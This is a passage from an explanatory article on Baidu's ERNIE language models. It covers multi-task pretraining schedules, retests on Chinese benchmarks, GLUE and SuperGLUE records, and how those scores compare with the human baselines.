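| Hidden-token prediction at every step, switching between the other three | 81.3 |
| Summing all the losses from the start | 81.4 |
| Hidden-token prediction at every step, Baidu's schedule for the other three | 81.7 |

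The reconstructed schedule did no better than training without auxiliary tasks. Keeping hidden-token prediction on throughout raised its score by 3.3 points, the highest result, and raised simple switching by 1.9 points. The likely reason is that when the schedule treats hidden-token prediction as one of four tasks, the model spends only a quarter of its training on it, or 2.5 billion tokens, while a model with no auxiliary tasks spends all 10 billion.

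Once that is corrected, the stages hardly matter. The best schedule beat a plain sum of losses by 0.3 points, about one standard deviation, and the paper describes the top three methods as performing similarly. Baidu's own experiment also suggests this. The schedule does have a practical advantage over a plain sum because it lets tasks use different kinds of input, which is necessary when one task uses query-title pairs from a search log and another uses shuffled paragraphs.

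The 78.4 is uncertain evidence against ERNIE 2.0, because Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz had to infer the algorithm from Baidu's description and four-task example, and three of their own four tasks were not Baidu's. They assumed that each step trains one task. Baidu's example supports this assumption, since its step counts add up to 200,000 only if no step is counted for two tasks. But Baidu's framework also allows token-level and sentence-level losses to be combined, and if Baidu's researchers kept training on knowledge masking alongside the other tasks, their method was closer to the one that scored 81.7.

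The released code does not settle the matter. In their notes, Sun and colleagues explain how to fine-tune ERNIE 2.0 but give pretraining instructions only for ERNIE 1.0.

The Toronto study more firmly supports the broader idea that a model benefits from several well-chosen tasks. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz trained a model on 32 billion tokens with their best combination of tasks. It averaged 80.1 on the GLUE server, against 76.1 for the same model trained only to predict hidden tokens. BERT-base scored 79.6 after training on 137 billion tokens. These are small amounts of training by later standards, and an auxiliary task that speeds up learning does not necessarily raise the level a model eventually reaches.

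### What became of the idea

Encoders are still widely used for search and classification, but most developers have returned to one main training task. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes two dominant families. One family, which includes ModernBERT and its multilingual relative mmBERT, predicts hidden tokens, as BERT did. The other uses replaced-token detection, in which a small network swaps some tokens for plausible alternatives and the main model judges whether each token is original or replaced.

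Much of the recent work on hidden-token prediction concerns how many tokens to hide. The Icelandic models in *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) train with 30% of tokens hidden, twice BERT's rate, and drop to 15% at the end. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) found that low rates suit classification and high rates suit retrieval, the task of finding relevant documents. They treated the two rates as separate tasks to be learned together, so they, like Baidu, had to work out how to combine tasks.

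They mixed the masking rates from the start of training. A 150-million-parameter model trained at 6% masking scored 89.5 on GLUE, and one trained at 50% scored 45.0 on BEIR, a retrieval test. Putting sequences with 5% and 50% masking in the same batch, with a separate output layer for each rate, roughly matched both results, with scores of 89.4 and 45.1. With a shared output layer, the scores were 88.9 and 44.7. Starting at 50% and lowering the rate to 6% during training gave only 88.8 on GLUE. That method never returns to the earlier rates, so it is closer to Baidu's "one task at a time" than to its staged schedule.

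Auxiliary tasks are still used. Shtopko and colleagues added one to replaced-token detection. Unlike most of Baidu's tasks, it repairs a specific fault in the main objective. A yes-or-no judgement gives the model little reason to remember which word it has read, and earlier models trained this way did badly at text similarity and retrieval. In the added task, the model has to reconstruct each token from its vectors for two others, one on either side, which mark the ends of a window of 3 to 12 tokens. The task has a weight of only 0.003 in the total loss, and the part of the network that performs it is discarded after training. The resulting English model has 31 million parameters and matches hidden-token models of similar size on a test of text similarity and retrieval.

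Some developers do train in stages, but with a different pair of tasks. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that models do better when they learn to predict the next token, as chatbots do, and then hidden tokens than when they learn to predict only hidden tokens. The Turkish encoder in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) follows this order. Other teams skip the first stage by converting a finished next-token model into an encoder. *NeoMME* (2026) traces this approach through several recent systems.

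Sun and colleagues at Baidu used "continual pretraining" to mean giving a model new tasks, but the term now usually means training it on new text. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) defines it as updating a pretrained language model with new unlabelled text, often from a different field, while trying to preserve its general ability. For example, developers made a Japanese model by training Meta's LLaMA 2 further on a mixture of Japanese and English. The training task normally stays the same, and for large language models it is next-token prediction. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this change as a shift in the unit of learning from a labelled task to a stream of text.

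Rehearsal is still used despite the change. Hou and colleagues describe a simple method of raising the learning rate again when new text is introduced and mixing in a small amount of the old text. With this method, models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned the new text with almost no loss on the old. ERNIE 2.0's training did something similar with tasks in 2019, warming up the learning rate for each new task while continuing to train on the earlier ones.

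## Results on Chinese tasks and the GLUE record

In the ERNIE 1.0 paper, Sun and colleagues compared their model with Google's Chinese BERT on five tasks, and ERNIE scored higher on all five.

| Task | What the model does | BERT | ERNIE 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Judges whether one sentence follows from another | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| LCQMC | Judges whether two questions have the same intent | 87.0 | 87.4 |
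| MSRA-NER | Finds names | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| ChnSentiCorp | Sorts reviews into positive and negative | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| NLPCC-DBQA | Picks out the answer to a question | 80.8 | 82.7 |

The test-set gains range from 0.4 to 1.9 points. Sun and colleagues attribute them to knowledge masking, although ERNIE was also trained on far more text.

### The retest in Harbin

Cui and colleagues, of the Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK, fine-tuned both models themselves. They ran each experiment ten times, chose the best learning rate for each model and added tasks with longer texts. They also included BERT-wwm, their own model, made by training Google's Chinese BERT further on Wikipedia with whole-word masking. These are the average test scores:

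| Task | Type of text | BERT | BERT-wwm | ERNIE 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Sentence pairs | 77.5 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| ChnSentiCorp | Reviews | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| LCQMC | Question pairs | 86.4 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| BQ Corpus | Question pairs | 84.6 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| THUCNews | News articles | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| CMRC 2018 (F1) | Wikipedia passages | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| CJRC (F1) | Court judgments | 74.3 | 74.4 | 73.9 |
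| DRCD (F1) | Wikipedia passages in Traditional characters | 88.8 | 89.0 | 82.3 |

This table includes three of Baidu's five tasks. ERNIE beat BERT on all three by 0.6 or 0.7 points, a small but real advantage on short texts. But BERT-wwm came within 0.3 points of ERNIE on each task after training on 24 million sentences, compared with ERNIE's 173 million. Hiding whole words, or just training BERT for longer, may therefore account for much of ERNIE's gain over BERT.

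ERNIE did slightly worse than BERT on news articles, court judgments and Wikipedia passages. In the ERNIE 2.0 paper, Sun and colleagues at Baidu also report that ERNIE 1.0 did worse than BERT on all three reading tasks they tried, which they attribute to the length of the training examples. ERNIE 1.0 was pretrained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, while BERT was pretrained on sequences of up to 512. Both models learn a separate vector for each position in the input, so ERNIE would have had to learn positions beyond the 128th during fine-tuning, and the long-text tasks in the Harbin tests had only 10,000 to 50,000 training examples each.

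### The Traditional Chinese result

On DRCD, a reading test in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, Cui and colleagues found that ERNIE 1.0 scored 6.5 points below BERT. Baidu reported a gap of 0.4 points, with ERNIE at 90.5 and BERT at 90.9.

Missing characters are the likely cause. Cui and colleagues could not find some common Traditional characters in ERNIE's vocabulary, though they note that they did not check thoroughly. This fits the ERNIE 1.0 paper, which describes converting the training text to Simplified characters. Models like ERNIE usually replace any character missing from their vocabulary with one generic "unknown" symbol, so they cannot tell such characters apart. Baidu may also have converted the DRCD passages before testing, which would have let ERNIE recognize their characters, but Sun and colleagues do not describe how they prepared DRCD.

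Cui and colleagues had to convert ERNIE's weights from Baidu's PaddlePaddle software to Google's TensorFlow. A faulty conversion is another possible cause, but it should have hurt every task. ERNIE was only 0.2 points behind on CMRC 2018, a similar test in Simplified characters, and their XNLI results were close to Baidu's. Converting Traditional text to Simplified characters before using ERNIE 1.0 is the obvious precaution.

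The DRCD figures also show how much scores depend on fine-tuning. Both papers tested the same Google BERT model, but it scored 90.9 in Baidu's paper and 88.8 in the Harbin paper. That difference is larger than any of ERNIE 1.0's gains over BERT, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

### ERNIE 2.0 and its Chinese rivals

ERNIE 2.0 no longer had ERNIE 1.0's weakness on long texts. In Baidu's tests, the base model beat BERT on all nine Chinese tasks, by margins from 0.2 points on BQ Corpus to 4.5 on NLPCC-DBQA. It scored 79.7 on XNLI and 93.4 on DRCD, while the large model scored 81.0 and 94.2. The base model only matched ERNIE 1.0 at finding names, where both scored 93.8.

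Outside researchers had little chance to check this. Baidu released the English versions of ERNIE 2.0, but at the end of 2020 Sun and colleagues' notes to the code still listed only one full-size Chinese model, ERNIE 1.0.

The strongest rivals of the same size came from the Harbin group. RoBERTa-wwm-ext combines whole-word masking with RoBERTa's training method, which drops BERT's next-sentence task and uses more text and longer training. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2020) trained MacBERT by replacing runs of one to four words with similar words, so the model had to correct a plausible sentence and never saw a mask symbol. They left both ERNIE models out of their comparison because the training data differed too much.

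A rough comparison is still possible, using each model's gain over the BERT scores that the same team obtained:

| Task | ERNIE 2.0 base | MacBERT base |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| ChnSentiCorp | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| LCQMC | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| BQ Corpus | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| CMRC 2018 (development set, F1) | +2.7 | +3.1 |
| DRCD (F1) | +2.5 | +4.7 |

ERNIE 2.0 gained more on three of the four short-text tasks, and MacBERT gained more on reading comprehension. Neither is clearly better overall, and their DRCD scores were almost the same, at 93.4 and 93.5.

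Baidu's later paper *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) compares ERNIE 2.0 large with a large Chinese RoBERTa on six tasks, three that test understanding and three that involve writing text. ERNIE 2.0 averaged 54.4 and RoBERTa 54.0. ERNIE led by less than a point on each understanding task, a much narrower margin than its lead over BERT.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested nine models on CLUE, a Chinese counterpart to GLUE with nine tasks, and also had people do the tasks.

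| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.2 |
| ERNIE-base | 69.7 |
| BERT-wwm-ext-base | 70.3 |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext-base | 71.2 |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | 74.9 |
| People | 85.1 |

The ERNIE that Xu and colleagues refer to is probably ERNIE 1.0, given what Baidu had released by then. They do not specify the version, and they describe the model as drawing on knowledge graphs, which is true of Tsinghua's ERNIE but not of Baidu's.

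ERNIE's half-point lead over BERT comes mostly from CMRC 2018, where it scored 3.6 points higher on exact answers. The Harbin group had found ERNIE half a point lower than BERT on the same measure. Without CMRC 2018, ERNIE's lead shrinks to about 0.1. Similarly, about two-thirds of RoBERTa-wwm-ext-base's lead over ERNIE comes from a pronoun task with only 290 test items. ERNIE beat every other base-size model at classifying news headlines, possibly because its training text included news.

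### From 83.6 to 90.1 on GLUE

On the English GLUE benchmark, Baidu reported a score of 83.6 for ERNIE 2.0 large, compared with 80.5 for BERT-large. The base model scored 80.6, about the same as BERT-large, which is three times its size. More than a third of the large model's gain came from RTE, a small inference task on which it scored 80.2, compared with 70.1 for BERT-large.

Sun and colleagues also compared ERNIE with XLNet, a model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, on the development sets. ERNIE scored higher on every task they compared except MNLI. They did not compare it with RoBERTa, which Facebook published in the same month. According to *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), the best entry on the GLUE leaderboard had already reached 83.9 by 24 May 2019, so ERNIE's 83.6 was not a record.

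The record came in December, when a new Baidu entry scored 90.1. Just behind it were Microsoft's MT-DNN-SMART with 89.9 and Google's T5 with 89.7. In its announcement in Synced, Baidu listed four changes to ERNIE 2.0:

- It used the mutual-information masking described earlier.
- It added a coreference task. The program replaced some of the expressions that refer to one person or thing, and the model had to judge whether the text still matched the original.
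- It used more dialogue data, which Baidu credits with better results on the Quora question pairs.
- It "optimized the model structure", with no further details.

Baidu published no ablation of these changes. The text of its announcement also omits scores for individual tasks and whether the entry was a single model or an ensemble (several models with combined predictions). Ensembles usually score higher, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 83.6 reflects a better model.

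Part of the rise in the GLUE score came from WNLI, a pronoun puzzle with 146 test items. GLUE weights its nine tasks equally, so one point on any task moves the total by 0.11, and a single WNLI answer is worth 0.68 points on the task and 0.08 on the total. ERNIE 2.0 large scored 67.8 on WNLI, or 99 correct answers. BERT scored 65.1, or 95 correct, which is what a program would get by always giving the more common answer.

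By December the leading models had almost solved WNLI. *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark*, a summary of MT-DNN-SMART's results, lists a WNLI score of 94.5. Baidu said that its entry had the best WNLI result, so it must have scored at least that. A rise from 67.8 to 94.5 adds 3.0 points to the average, so this small task accounted for nearly half of ERNIE's improvement since July. ERNIE's lead over MT-DNN-SMART was also so small that three more correct answers on WNLI would have raised the Microsoft model's average to 90.1.

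### What the human score means

Press reports compared the record with a human score of about 87, which MIT Technology Review attributed to "the average person". The figure comes from Nangia and Bowman, who paid non-expert crowd workers to do the nine tasks. The workers learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. They averaged 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman call a conservative estimate. Microsoft's MT-DNN reached that score before ERNIE did, as Microsoft (2019) announced in June.

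A breakdown by task shows why a model can score above 87.1 without understanding language as well as people do. The table gives task scores for a later Baidu entry, which had an overall score of 91.1 on 1 January 2022, according to the copy of the leaderboard in *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023). Where a task has two measures, the table gives their average.

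| Task | People | Later ERNIE entry |
|---|---|---|
| Quora question pairs (QQP) | 70.0 | 83.1 |
| Sentences with the same meaning (MRPC) | 83.6 | 92.9 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 66.4 | 75.5 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| Degree of similarity (STS-B) | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Pronoun puzzle (WNLI) | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 92.4 | 92.0 |
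| Inference (RTE) | 93.6 | 92.6 |

Nearly all of ERNIE's lead over humans comes from the first four tasks. On the other five, it matched humans or scored slightly lower, even two years after the record.

Training is a likely reason for the difference. Labellers' habits partly determine whether two Quora questions count as duplicates or an odd sentence counts as grammatical. A model can pick up those habits from the 364,000 labelled pairs in the Quora training set, but a person can't pick them up from 20 examples. When Nangia and Bowman gave BERT similarly little training data, they concluded that classifying sentences from few examples was still a challenge for such models.

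Teams also raised their scores in ways that have little to do with understanding. Zhong and colleagues, who led the January 2022 table with 91.3, trained their model further on predicted answers to the unlabelled WNLI test items. This brought their WNLI score to 97.9, above the human score, but the method requires access to the test questions in advance.

### After the record

GLUE's organisers had already responded to scores like these with SuperGLUE, a harder set of eight tasks published in 2019. The human score on SuperGLUE is 89.8, and according to Microsoft's *News & features* page, both Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 had passed it by early January 2021. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 took first place in July 2021 with 90.6, ahead of an improved T5 at 90.4 and DeBERTa at 90.3. ERNIE 3.0 could write text as well as classify it, and Baidu trained it with a knowledge graph, which it had not used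 for ERNIE 1.0 or 2.0. People still did better on four of the eight tasks, including the pronoun puzzle, where they scored 100 and ERNIE 3.0 scored 97.3.

GLUE has since become a routine test for training methods and small models. For example, *ElaLoRA* (2025) uses it to assess a more efficient fine-tuning method, and *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses five of its nine tasks. GLUE can no longer separate the strongest systems. In the table that Zhong and colleagues copied, the nine models' scores were within one point of each other.

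Baidu also used ERNIE in its own products. The company said the share of searches satisfied by the top result had risen by 16 percentage points, and it credited ERNIE's use in answering questions. That would be a large practical effect, since Baidu had about 70% of the Chinese search market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu tops Microsoft and Google in teaching AI to understand human language*. But Baidu did not explain how it measured satisfaction or what else had changed in the search engine. The figure comes from its third-quarter 2019 results, before the record GLUE entry. According to MIT Technology Review, Baidu also used ERNIE to remove duplicate stories from its news feed and to improve the answers of its voice assistant, Xiao Du.

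Baidu has since extended the ERNIE name to a family of generative models and to the chatbot ERNIE Bot, which it launched in 2023.
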